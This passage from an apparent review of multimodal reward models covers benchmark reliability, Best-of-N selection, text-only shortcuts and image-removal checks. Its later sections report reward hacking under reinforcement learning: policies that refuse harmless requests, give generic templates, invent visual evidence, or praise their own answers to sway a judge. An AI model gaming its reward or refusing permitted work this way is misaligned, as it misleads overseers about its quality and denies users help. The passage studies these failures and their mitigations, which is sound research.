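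On Multimodal RewardBench, excluding safety and the short visual questions, the two heads scored 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the head trained on the larger drops scored 78.4% and the other scored 72.0%. The order reversed on the reasoning pairs, where the head trained on the larger drops scored 56.8% and the other scored 63.4%.

Two heads with the same benchmark score can differ in how accurately they judge a particular policy's answers. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of pairs with invented objects and pairs with wrong counts. Head A judges 80% of the object pairs and 60% of the counting pairs correctly, and head B does the reverse, so both score 70%. If a policy invents objects in nine cases out of ten and miscounts in the tenth, head A will be right 78% of the time and head B 62%.

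The 6.4-point gap is almost three standard errors for 749 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. However, the researchers trained each head only once, so variation between training runs could still contribute. The gap is also on another static benchmark, so it shows that a difference can appear on one benchmark but not another. It doesn't show that benchmarks fail to predict real use.

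The reason for the gap is also uncertain. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. Li and colleagues drew the low-drop quarter from pairs where the change comes after that cutoff, so CLIP could not detect it. The two heads may differ because of where the changes occur in the caption rather than what kind of error they learned to detect.

### Choosing among sixteen responses

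Li and colleagues then tested their heads in Best-of-N. Qwen3-VL policies with two and eight billion parameters each wrote 16 responses to 2,500 prompts, which covered image captions, MathVista, MMMU and 500 hard questions written by Claude. These are the results for the hard questions, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Selection method | 2-billion policy | 8-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
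| Single answer, no selection | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood, no reward training | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Head on 2-billion backbone | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Head on 8-billion backbone | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selection | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The log-likelihood method picks the response to which an untrained two-billion-parameter backbone assigns the highest probability. This method scores 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, 11 points below the version of the two-billion-parameter head used in these tests, but the head had no statistically clear advantage over it in selecting answers.

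Which of the two heads selects better answers depends on the policy. The larger head is better by 2.0 points on the small policy's answers and worse by 3.6 points on the large policy's. On Multimodal RewardBench, the larger head leads by 5.6 points when safety and short visual questions are excluded. These results don't support using benchmark rank to choose between the heads, but the differences in the table are small. If two heads gave different results on 15% of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 points.

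On MathVista and MMMU, majority vote beat the reward heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points, so a builder would have done better with voting than with a reward model. On captions, where there is no single answer to vote on, the reward heads did no better than the policy's ordinary output.

An experiment with planted errors helps explain the captioning result. The researchers added copies of the policy's own captions to the pool, each with one added error. Every scoring method ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference in score was usually small compared with the spread of scores among the real captions, and the errors in the selected captions hardly changed.

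In the kitchen example, the head can score "six oranges" below "five oranges" when the other words are the same. Sixteen real captions also differ in length, order, detail and wording, and these differences can affect the score more than the error does. Altered-caption pairs lack the variation that makes selection hard. Yang and colleagues point out that existing multimodal benchmarks compare only two responses at a time, while Best-of-N and GRPO require ranking many.

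### Retraining on the policy's own errors

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the altered captions with the policy's own outputs. For questions with known answers, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For captions, they used CHAIR, a measure that compares the objects a caption mentions with those labelled in the COCO image collection. This gave 3,462 pairs, about 30% of them captions.

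The next table shows the share of selected captions that mention at least one object not in the image. The figures are averages over two sets of COCO prompts and both policies:

| Selection method | Captions with an invented object (%) | VL-RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no selection | 37.1 | |
| Random choice from 16 | 39.0 | |
| 8-billion head trained on altered captions | 39.6 | 68.2 |
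| 2-billion head trained on checked outputs | 32.0 | 61.5 |
| Perfect selection | 7.6 | |

The new head cut the hallucination rate by 5.1 points compared with ordinary output (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). The cut is about 7 points compared with a random choice from the same 16 captions, which is a fairer test of selection. That is still less than half of the possible improvement.

The same head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 66.9% for the original two-billion head (67.9% for the version used in the selection tests). Its accuracy on the benchmark's hallucination pairs, which contain other models' responses, fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though it was better at avoiding hallucinations in this policy's captions. A builder who chose between the two heads by hallucination accuracy alone would have rejected the one that worked better for this policy.

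The researchers attribute this to what each test compares. Benchmark pairs contrast other models' responses, often with errors that annotators picked out, and altered captions resemble these pairs. The retrained head learned to separate one policy's successes from its failures, the same task it performed in Best-of-N. Most of its training pairs were right and wrong answers to questions, so it plausibly lost some skill in areas those pairs don't cover.

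According to the paper's abstract, the retrained head scores lower on every reward benchmark, but in the results table it scored 53.9% on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, against 53.3% for the head it replaced. The loss on VL-RewardBench can also be avoided with the four-billion-parameter backbone. A fresh head trained on 2,400 checked pairs scored 61.6%, but the altered-caption head scored 69.0% after further training on those pairs, a point more than before. Starting with the altered-caption head didn't help at two billion parameters, where both heads scored 61.5%.

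The captioning gain also needs caution. The training pairs came from the same pools of responses as the test, so a version trained without any pairs from the second COCO set gives better evidence. It lowered the hallucination rate on that set by 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9). However, CHAIR was still used both to label the training pairs and to measure the result. CHAIR checks only the types of object that COCO labels, and a caption can score well by mentioning fewer things. An independent check of accuracy and detail would show how much the captions improved.

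On questions, the retrained head selected answers only about as well as the eight-billion head trained on altered captions. Li and colleagues got a similar result for generated images, where a head retrained on automatically checked outputs raised the share that passed the check by 5.4 points over random selection. In both settings they retrained only once, and every head was small and sat on a frozen backbone. A fully trained reward model such as BaseReward has far more capacity and might do well on both kinds of comparison.

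### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the range of reward models in each study, as it did with text models. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If *r* is the correlation in a wide group, and *k* is the spread of scores in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrow group should be

*r*_narrow = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

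The 16 judges' scores on VL-RewardBench have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Among reward models with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a correlation of 0.93 would shrink to 0.25, assuming the same linear relationship and the same scatter around it. The two altered-caption heads that Li and colleagues compared in selection both score about 68% on VL-RewardBench, so unsurprisingly this score didn't predict which would do better.

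The range can't explain all of these results. The log-likelihood method selects about as well as the two-billion head despite scoring 11 points lower, and the retrained head beat other heads on captions while scoring more than 6 points below them. These gaps are far larger than those between most of the recommended options in the BaseReward study.

The type of reward model probably matters too. The high multimodal correlations all come from general-purpose models that write a judgement, whereas Li and colleagues tested scalar heads. A judge's ability to solve the question transfers from one set of responses to another, while a small head relies only on the differences it learned from its training pairs. Scalar models as a class may not be the problem, though, since benchmark scores predicted Best-of-N results well in Malik and colleagues' study of text reward models. Nobody has run a multimodal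 version of that study, with a few dozen generative and scalar reward models selecting from the same pools of responses.

Majority vote helps show how useful any reward model is for a given policy. On Li and colleagues' hard questions, the large policy gave its most common answer in 85% of samples on average, and that answer was wrong about a third of the time. Repeating the question therefore helped little, and every scoring method beat the vote. On MathVista and MMMU, agreement was a good sign of correctness, and the vote beat the scoring methods. A reward model's large gain over single answers can therefore be much less impressive when compared with the vote. But the vote is the same for every reward model tested, so it can't create or remove a correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their results.

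Whether selection helps also depends on the kind of question. On maths problems where most of the information was in the text, using Tu and colleagues' seven judges to select answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.2% on average, but on problems that depended more on the image, it lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 49.0%. A judge could therefore score well on a benchmark with mostly the first kind of problem and still lower accuracy on the second.

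A high benchmark score is good evidence that a general-purpose judge will select better answers than a much weaker one, especially on questions like those in the benchmark. When two trained reward models score only a few points apart, the benchmark doesn't reliably show which will select better answers, so a builder needs to compare them on responses from the policy they will score.

### Why Best-of-N is weaker evidence than a training run

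Even a test on the right policy's responses puts little pressure on the reward model. The distance that Best-of-N moves the output from the original policy, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8, the KL divergence is 1.20, and its square root, the distance used in Gao and colleagues' formula, is 1.10. In their worked example, true quality peaks at a distance of 2, so with eight samples the gain is already 80% of its maximum and still rising. A Best-of-8 test would therefore look like a success, even though a training run with the same reward model could go far beyond the peak.

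Results can change with the number of responses, even within the range that Best-of-N covers. Tu and colleagues trained a reward model to score reasoning steps and compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same role on the *ViLBench* test set. Their model led by 1.2 points when choosing among four responses and by 4.6 points when choosing among 16.

Best-of-N also tests the reward model only on responses that the current policy already writes. If none of the eight responses invents a newspaper, the test can't reveal that the reward model rewards invented newspapers. In reinforcement learning, one such response is enough to start making them more common. Best-of-N can't reveal the problem of flat scores either.

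Li and colleagues' training experiment shows that a reward model's performance at selecting answers may carry over little to training. They trained the two-billion-parameter policy with DPO on pairs of its own responses. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. This fell to 39.0% with pairs picked by the eight-billion head, 41.4% with pairs labelled by the automatic checks and 41.2% with random pairs. The eight-billion head had been no better than chance at selecting captions, yet its pairs gave the lowest rate, partly because the captions became 7% shorter. With 500 captions per test, these differences are too small to show that the choice of pairs mattered. DPO is also a less demanding test of a reward model than GRPO.

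Image editing offers a clearer case of a judge that failed under reinforcement learning. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained specialised reward models for editing and tested them on a benchmark, in Best-of-N and in reinforcement learning. Their models did well in all three. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model much larger than their smallest, was right on about 61% of the benchmark's pairs overall, which should be enough to improve a little on random selection. But when used as the reward in training, it did not give the policy a useful signal, and the paper reports that such models often made training unstable or caused the policy to collapse.

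*Trust Your Critic* (2026) reports a similar problem with newer models. On the editing task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen3-VL-32B scores 67.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 61.7%. But in the paper's experiments, a larger general-purpose Qwen3-VL judge was not reliably a better reward for training an image editor. The judges often overlooked small changes and gave scores that were too high. An 8B reward model trained for the task produced a better editor.

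Best-of-N is still worth running first, because one pool of responses can test every candidate reward model. The useful baselines are a random choice, a majority vote where answers can be matched, and the backbone's own log-likelihood, each compared at several values of N. A reward model that loses to these baselines on the builder's own policy is a poor candidate for a training run, whatever its benchmark score.

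## Do reward models look at the image?

A reward model that selects good answers on one set of prompts may be scoring them mainly by their wording. A text-only shortcut is a pattern in the wording that predicts the preferred response without the image, and it fails when new responses don't follow that pattern.

In the preference dataset POVID, the preferred answers are standard answers to questions about images, and the rejected ones are the same answers with hallucinations inserted. For the kitchen photo, the preferred answer might be "Two mugs and a bowl of oranges," and the rejected one "Two mugs and a bowl of oranges, with a folded newspaper beside them and warm light coming through the curtains." A person would check the photo for the newspaper. But the inserted details often have little to do with the question, so a reward model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant description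 instead of checking the photo.

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on POVID with the images removed. It still ranked 99.5% of held-out POVID pairs correctly, compared with 100% for a model trained and tested with the images. When the researchers slightly edited the two responses in one example, neither model scored the better one higher.

Length explains only part of the text-only model's accuracy. The preferred response is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter response would do fairly well. But when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test set, the model's accuracy fell only slightly, so it must have learned subtler patterns too.

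Other ways of making rejected responses have similar problems. Li, Fan and colleagues, whose reward head learned to prefer human-written captions regardless of accuracy, also trained a model with captions of other images as the rejected responses. It reached 99% accuracy in training but did slightly worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the same backbone with no reward training. They attribute this to the model relying on length and style. Matching a caption to an image's topic is also easy and teaches a model little about small errors.

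### Three datasets, nine tests

To find out how far such shortcuts carry over, Li, Wen and colleagues trained scalar reward models on three datasets and tested each model on all three. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, labelled the pairs in VLFeedback. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's responses. POVID was the third. The backbone was InternVL2-8B, and no image appeared in both the training and test sets. These are the accuracies in per cent:

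| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they didn't. The model with the perfect score on POVID did worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

The researchers then removed the images during training, testing or both, always using the same dataset for both stages:

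| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model that never receives an image loses only 1.2 points of accuracy, so the wording is enough to predict most labels in these datasets. That alone doesn't prove that a normally trained model ignores the image. The last row is more direct evidence, because accuracy falls by only 2.8 points when a model trained with images is tested without them.

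The shortcut lowers accuracy most when the wording points to the wrong answer. To find those cases, Li, Wen and colleagues split pairs from the other two datasets into those the text-only model ranked correctly and those it got wrong. The normal model was 39.5 points less accurate on the second group, averaged over the six combinations of training and test data, with a range from 14.2 to 57.5. For example, if the text-only model got 60% of pairs right and the normal model got 68%, the average gap would mean the normal model was about 84% accurate on the first group and 44% on the second.

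Some of this gap would probably exist without any shortcut. Pairs that one model misjudges tend to be harder or badly labelled, and two models with the same starting weights and training labels tend to make similar mistakes. Sorting the pairs with a second model that does receive the images would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include this control.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations for the poor transfer. Training on 3,000 VLFeedback prompts instead of 79,000 lowered accuracy on the other datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%, and the smaller set still transferred better than POVID with 16,000 prompts. Splitting each image into more pieces gave the models finer visual detail and helped those trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from six pieces to twelve barely narrowed the gap between helpful and misleading wording. Larger backbones were more accurate overall,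 but the model trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V at two, four and eight billion parameters.

### Training with a text-only twin

The proposed remedy uses the shortcut to find the pairs where it fails. Li, Wen and colleagues start with two identical copies of a reward model. The main model trains on preference pairs with their images, and its text-only twin trains on the same pairs without them. Each computes the usual Bradley-Terry loss for every pair. The main model's loss is then multiplied by this weight:

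weight = twin's loss / (main model's loss + twin's loss)

When the twin predicts a pair's label easily, its loss is small and the pair counts for less, while pairs it gets wrong count for more. The algorithm treats the weight as a constant when it updates the main model, and the twin trains on its own unweighted loss. After training, the developers discard the twin, so scoring takes no extra compute.

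Here are the weights for two pairs about the kitchen photo. In the easy pair, the rejected response is full of irrelevant description. In the hard pair, it is the polished response with the invented newspaper, which the twin prefers. The probabilities are those that each model gives to the correct label:

| Pair | Twin's probability | Twin's loss | Main model's probability | Main model's loss | Weight |
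|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Hard | 20% | 1.61 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The hard pair gets 2.3 times the weight of the easy one. But if the main model also gave the hard pair's label a probability of only 20%, the two losses would be equal and the weight would be 0.50. The largest weights therefore go to pairs where the image has already started to help. Neither model can predict a wrong label, so mislabeled pairs get no special emphasis, which is useful. The drawback is that difficult visual pairs get none at first either.

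The paper also interprets the weight using information theory. If the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty that the text leaves about the label, the weight should be roughly 1 / (2 − ρ). This is 0.5 when the image removes none of that uncertainty and 1 when it removes all of it. The easy pair's weight is below 0.5 because the twin happens to do better than the main model on that pair.

With this weighting, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gap between helpful and misleading wording narrowed in all six combinations, which suggests that shortcuts caused a good part of it. The gain on unfamiliar datasets grew with backbone size, from 6.4 points at two billion parameters to 6.8 at four billion and 10.4 at eight billion.

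Li, Wen and colleagues also used the reward models in Best-of-64, choosing among InternVL2-8B's answers on three tests. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Wild tests open-ended conversation, and MMHal-V tests for hallucinations. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers, and higher scores are better:

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Wild | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
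| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, with twin | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, with twin | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, with twin | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Training with the twin improved all nine results, though some gains were very small. Without it, selection with the POVID and RLHF-V models was worse than no selection in three of six cases. Good data mattered at least as much as the method. On MM-Vet and LLaVA-Wild, the standard VLFeedback model beat the POVID and RLHF-V models even when those two were trained with a twin.

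The method is worth trying for a team that has to use pairs with artificial errors. It requires a second model during training, and the paper doesn't test the resulting reward models in reinforcement learning.

### Does text-only preference data make the problem worse?

Zhang and colleagues' advice to add text-only preference data doesn't necessarily conflict with these findings, because a text-only pair differs from an image pair with the image removed. Without the photo, a model has no evidence of whether there is a newspaper on the table, so it can only learn patterns in how the two responses are written. In a pair of answers to an arithmetic question, the text contains everything needed to decide which is right. Text-only pairs like this can teach general judgement, though they may still strengthen a model's reliance on wording.

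The results in *MSRL* fit the more hopeful view, since its text-only stage improved the hallucination score as well as the others. It may also help that, in the last stage of training, the model has to caption the image before comparing the responses, which gives its text-trained judgement a description to work from. But the paper's main experiments don't test the model with the images removed, so it is unclear how much its verdicts depend on them.

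The experiments in *BaseReward* can't settle the question. Models trained on text-only datasets got much lower hallucination scores than models trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR. But on the short visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues report 83.0% to 85.8% for models trained on text-only data and 79.5% to 84.1% for models trained on those two datasets or the R1-Reward data. Text-only training doesn't seem to stop a model from using the image, unless many of those questions can be answered from the wording. The skill probably comes from pretraining, because Li, Fan and colleagues got 89.2% on the same category from a backbone with no reward training.

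The high hallucination scores of the models trained on multimodal data are also ambiguous, because a model could earn them either by checking the image or by recognising how hallucinated answers are usually written. VL-RewardBench takes some of its hallucination pairs from POVID, although the benchmark's filtering may have removed the most obvious writing patterns.

To settle the question, researchers would have to train reward models with and without added text-only pairs, test each model with and without the images, and report accuracy separately for pairs where the wording misleads. If text-only data teach general judgement, accuracy on those pairs should hold steady or rise. If they strengthen reliance on wording, it should fall, even if the overall score improves.

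Training with a twin would not automatically solve this problem. For a text-only pair, the main model and the twin receive the same input, so their losses should be similar and the pair's weight should be about 0.5, which is more than the easy image pair gets in the example above. A builder who combines the two methods may want to set the weight for text-only pairs by hand.

### Testing with the image removed or swapped

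A builder can check a finished reward model without further training by scoring every test pair with its own image, then again with no image, with a plain grey image and with a photo from another prompt. For a scalar model, the builder compares the difference between the two responses' scores under each condition. With the kitchen photo, the plain response scores 1.5 higher than the newspaper response. If it still scores 1.4 higher with a grey image, the ranking comes almost entirely from the wording, but if it scores 1.0 lower, the photo changed the ranking.

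The overall drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because it also depends on how many pairs can be judged from the text alone. Suppose the wording reveals the answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and a reward model uses the image perfectly in the other ten. It scores 100% with images and about 95% without them, since it can guess half of those ten. The five-point drop would suggest that the model barely uses the image, although it does so whenever the text isn't enough. Accuracy on the pairs that a text-only model gets wrong is therefore a better measure.

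The clearest test uses two photos for which the right answer differs. The builder keeps the two kitchen responses and adds a second photo that shows coffee, oranges and a folded newspaper, so the newspaper response should now win. A scalar model that ignores images will rank the responses the same way both times and be wrong once, so it can't score above 50% on a set of such matched photos. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for image generation. Training on pairs that share an image but differ in the prompt restored visual skills that ordinary preference training had weakened.

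Several details can distort the results:

- **Grey and missing images can give opposite answers.** In a driving task in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), the small model SmolVLM chose the same action for 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but for only 10% when there was no image. The change of format may matter more than the lost content.
- **Generative models can disagree with themselves.** In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its answer on an identical image 2% of the time and Kimi K3 79% of the time. A builder should measure this first by running the test twice with the original images.
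- **A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one.** *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 vision-language models as judges and concluded that irrelevant images destabilised their verdicts without informing them. It measured how often a verdict changed, whether it moved towards what the image showed, and how much a small edit to the prompt could change by itself.
- **Harmless edits can change scores too.** Li, Fan and colleagues edited captions without making them false. A method that scores captions by their probability still preferred the original 91% of the time, so its preference for unaltered captions is poor evidence that it checks facts.

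The most relevant recent results are from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which withheld the images from general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 57.9% on the VL-RewardBench benchmark and from 66.5% to 65.5% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. The largest drop for any of the six models was 4.0 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without images.

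The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have beaten GPT-4o without using the images. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as more informative, though it did so in a separate step and without the images. Making the answers similar in length reduced the bias but left most of it.

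The judges often had the visual ability they needed. The same model would often answer a question correctly when asked directly, but then, as a judge, pick a response that contradicted its answer. Zou and colleagues therefore have the judge correct both responses against the image, merge them into one reference, and compare the original responses with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge to 75.8%, and to 45.3% on the pairs where the less informative answer was better. In a timing test with another model, the method roughly doubled the time per pair, so it suits data filtering better than a training loop.

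Reward models built on newer backbones still need to be checked for whether they use the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) asked models whether an object was present after replacing it in the image with a different one. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes 34% of the time and InternVL3-8B 37%. A reward model built on either could inherit this weakness, and preference training might reduce it or make it worse.

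None of these newer studies tested a recent trained reward model such as BaseReward or R1-Reward, so they don't show how much those models depend on the image. Testing a scalar model on VL-RewardBench without the images would take only one more scoring pass over 1,250 pairs. This test would be easy to add to any paper that introduces a reward model. It would be a sensible precaution before using one for training, since *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) found that a policy can also learn to earn its reward without relying on the image.

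## What goes wrong under reinforcement learning, and what reduces it?

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking directly by training Qwen3-VL policies with 2 to 32 billion parameters on rewards with known flaws.

In their main task, each prompt combines an image with a request, and the policy should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers first trained each policy on about 2,400 example responses, then ran GRPO on 649 other prompts, 36% of them risky.

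### Three rewards and their loopholes

The outcome-only reward depends on the type of request and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot":

| Request | Policy refuses | Policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

If a policy assigns probability *p* to a request being risky rather than harmless, its expected reward is 4.5*p* − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5*p* for answering. Refusing is therefore better rewarded whenever *p* is above one third. Since 36% of the training prompts are risky, a policy that couldn't tell risky prompts from harmless ones would get the most reward by refusing everything. The content of an answer also makes no difference to the reward. A policy asked what is on the kitchen table could reply "This picture shows several everyday things" and get about as much reward as for naming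 the mugs and oranges.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer:

keyword score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

With "Two mugs and a bowl of oranges" as the reference, "Mugs and some fruit" contains two of the reference's seven words and scores 1.6. The response with the invented newspaper contains all seven, so it scores the full 3.0.

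The evidence-aware reward also checks the response against the image, in one of two ways. In the keyword version, a larger model lists the things in the image in advance. The reward gives credit for words on the list and deducts points for content words that are in neither the list nor the reference. It would penalise "newspaper", but would give "The oranges are in the mugs" credit for naming two listed objects. In the other version, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B judges whether the response's claims fit the image.

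### What the policies learned

Yao and colleagues describe three types of failure. A policy may refuse harmless requests, invent visual evidence to support an answer, or give the same template whatever the prompt. To measure the damage, they had Qwen3-VL-235B judge responses to 320 test prompts. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that this judge classed as hacking, mainly needless refusals and generic answers. The worse rate is the share that it scored below the starting model's response to the same prompt. All figures are percentages:

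| Policy size | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, evidence by keyword | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 40.0 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 35.3 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 41.7 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 26.4 |

Larger policies hacked less, but the choice of reward mattered as much as size. The four-billion-parameter policy trained with the answer-aware reward hacked slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the outcome-only reward. The answer-aware reward's advantage probably comes from its keyword score, because the rest of that reward still favours refusing once *p* passes 36%.

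With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the largest policy's responses were worse than before training. The best combination still left 26.4% worse, although the average score rose by 0.22 on a ten-point scale. Some of that 26.4% may be noise, since two samples from the same model would also get different scores, and the study doesn't report a comparison of such samples. The judge's prompt also identified which response came from the trained model, which could have biased the scores.

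Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest policy with the outcome-only reward. Refusing those requests always receives a reward under that scheme, so the increase is expected. But the test set also gained ambiguous requests, so part of the increase may come from a harder test.

The third measure, the newly rewarded failure rate, covers only the prompts where the trained policy's response earned more reward than the starting model's. It is the share of those responses that the judge classed as hacking. In several runs it was higher than the overall hacking rate, and Yao and colleagues take this as proof that training creates failures. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it ignores whether the starting model had already failed on the same prompt. Suppose the reward rose on 200 prompts, with these results:

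| | Starting response acceptable | Starting response failed |
|---|---|---|
| New response acceptable | 120 | 30 |
| New response failed | 20 | 30 |

The newly rewarded failure rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. But training caused only 20 of those failures and fixed 30 others. The drop in average quality under the outcome-only reward is better evidence that training did harm.

### When checking the image helps

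Checking evidence by keyword increased hacking at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. An increase of 2.2 points is only about seven responses, so no single result is strong evidence, but all four are less likely to have risen by chance. Yao and colleagues attribute this to policies that name listed objects without describing the scene. The hacking rate can't confirm their explanation, because the judge's instructions for that measure don't mention invented objects.

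On a second task, answering questions about charts, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-235B for the evidence check, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. That is plausible, but they changed the task as well as the check. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned what that model accepts.

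The chart task also included a run that rewarded only the format of the answer. The reward rose to 4.7 times its initial value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.

### Why the algorithm mattered

Yao and colleagues then compared three algorithms under a reward they had made very easy to exploit. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned +5. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1, with a further deduction for length.

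Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the mean it subtracts leaves out the response being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the two ways of subtracting a mean differ only by a constant factor (8/7 in a group of eight), so the important difference is the division. DAPO keeps the division but is designed to discard groups in which all rewards are equal. It also normally lets a token's probability rise further before clipping.

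The next table gives the advantages in a group of eight where every response is either the +5 sentence or a short response that earns −1:

| Group | Response | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 sentence appears once | The sentence | +2.65 | +6.00 |
| | Each other response | −0.38 | −0.86 |
| +5 sentence appears four times | The sentence | +1.00 | +3.43 |
| | Each other response | −1.00 | −3.43 |

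RLOO's advantages are 2.3 to 3.4 times as large. Common optimisers such as Adam cancel much of an overall difference in size, but the reward still has more influence relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

For policies of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues attribute this drop to DAPO's separate clipping limits, which they think help larger models keep their responses varied. But their settings list only one limit, 0.2, so it isn't clear that they used separate limits.

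They recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. However, each run stopped after two passes through the data, and GRPO's reward rose most slowly, so it may just have needed more time to learn the same sentence. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would help settle this.

The ranking may also depend on the scale of the reward. The hybrid reward that Zhang and colleagues used with BaseReward stays between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation within a group can't exceed 0.5. Dividing by it makes GRPO's advantages larger than RLOO's in every group where the rewards differ. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how this division can cause reward hacking in image generators when a reward model gives similar images nearly equal scores. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropping the division worked better with noisy reward-model scores for text. GRPO's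 better result in the template test is therefore poor evidence that it is the safest choice for a learned reward model.

### From formulas to learned reward models

Yao and colleagues used one family of policies, a model rather than people as the final judge, and automated rewards. None of those rewards was a learned preference model like BaseReward, so applying the findings to such models is an inference. Two other studies make that inference more plausible.

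*Vero* (2026) describes visual reasoning training in which a language model judged the open-ended responses. In early runs, the policy began to praise its own answers in ways that could raise its score. Stricter instructions to the judge, with a penalty for such comments, stopped this. A scalar reward model can't be instructed this way, so a builder would have to retrain it or add a separate penalty.

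Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used Bradley-Terry reward models, the same type as BaseReward, but only for text. They trained a policy with 35 billion parameters on counselling replies and on short stories. The reward kept rising in both tasks, while scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell:

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
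|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses with their rewards, looked for bad habits in the responses that training was about to reinforce, and could propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checked every training response against the current list of penalties and deducted 0.5 points for each match.

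Many of these habits are harmless in a single response, so a judge that reads one response at a time could easily miss them. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to include the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits didn't prevent hacking.

### When a video model stops using the video

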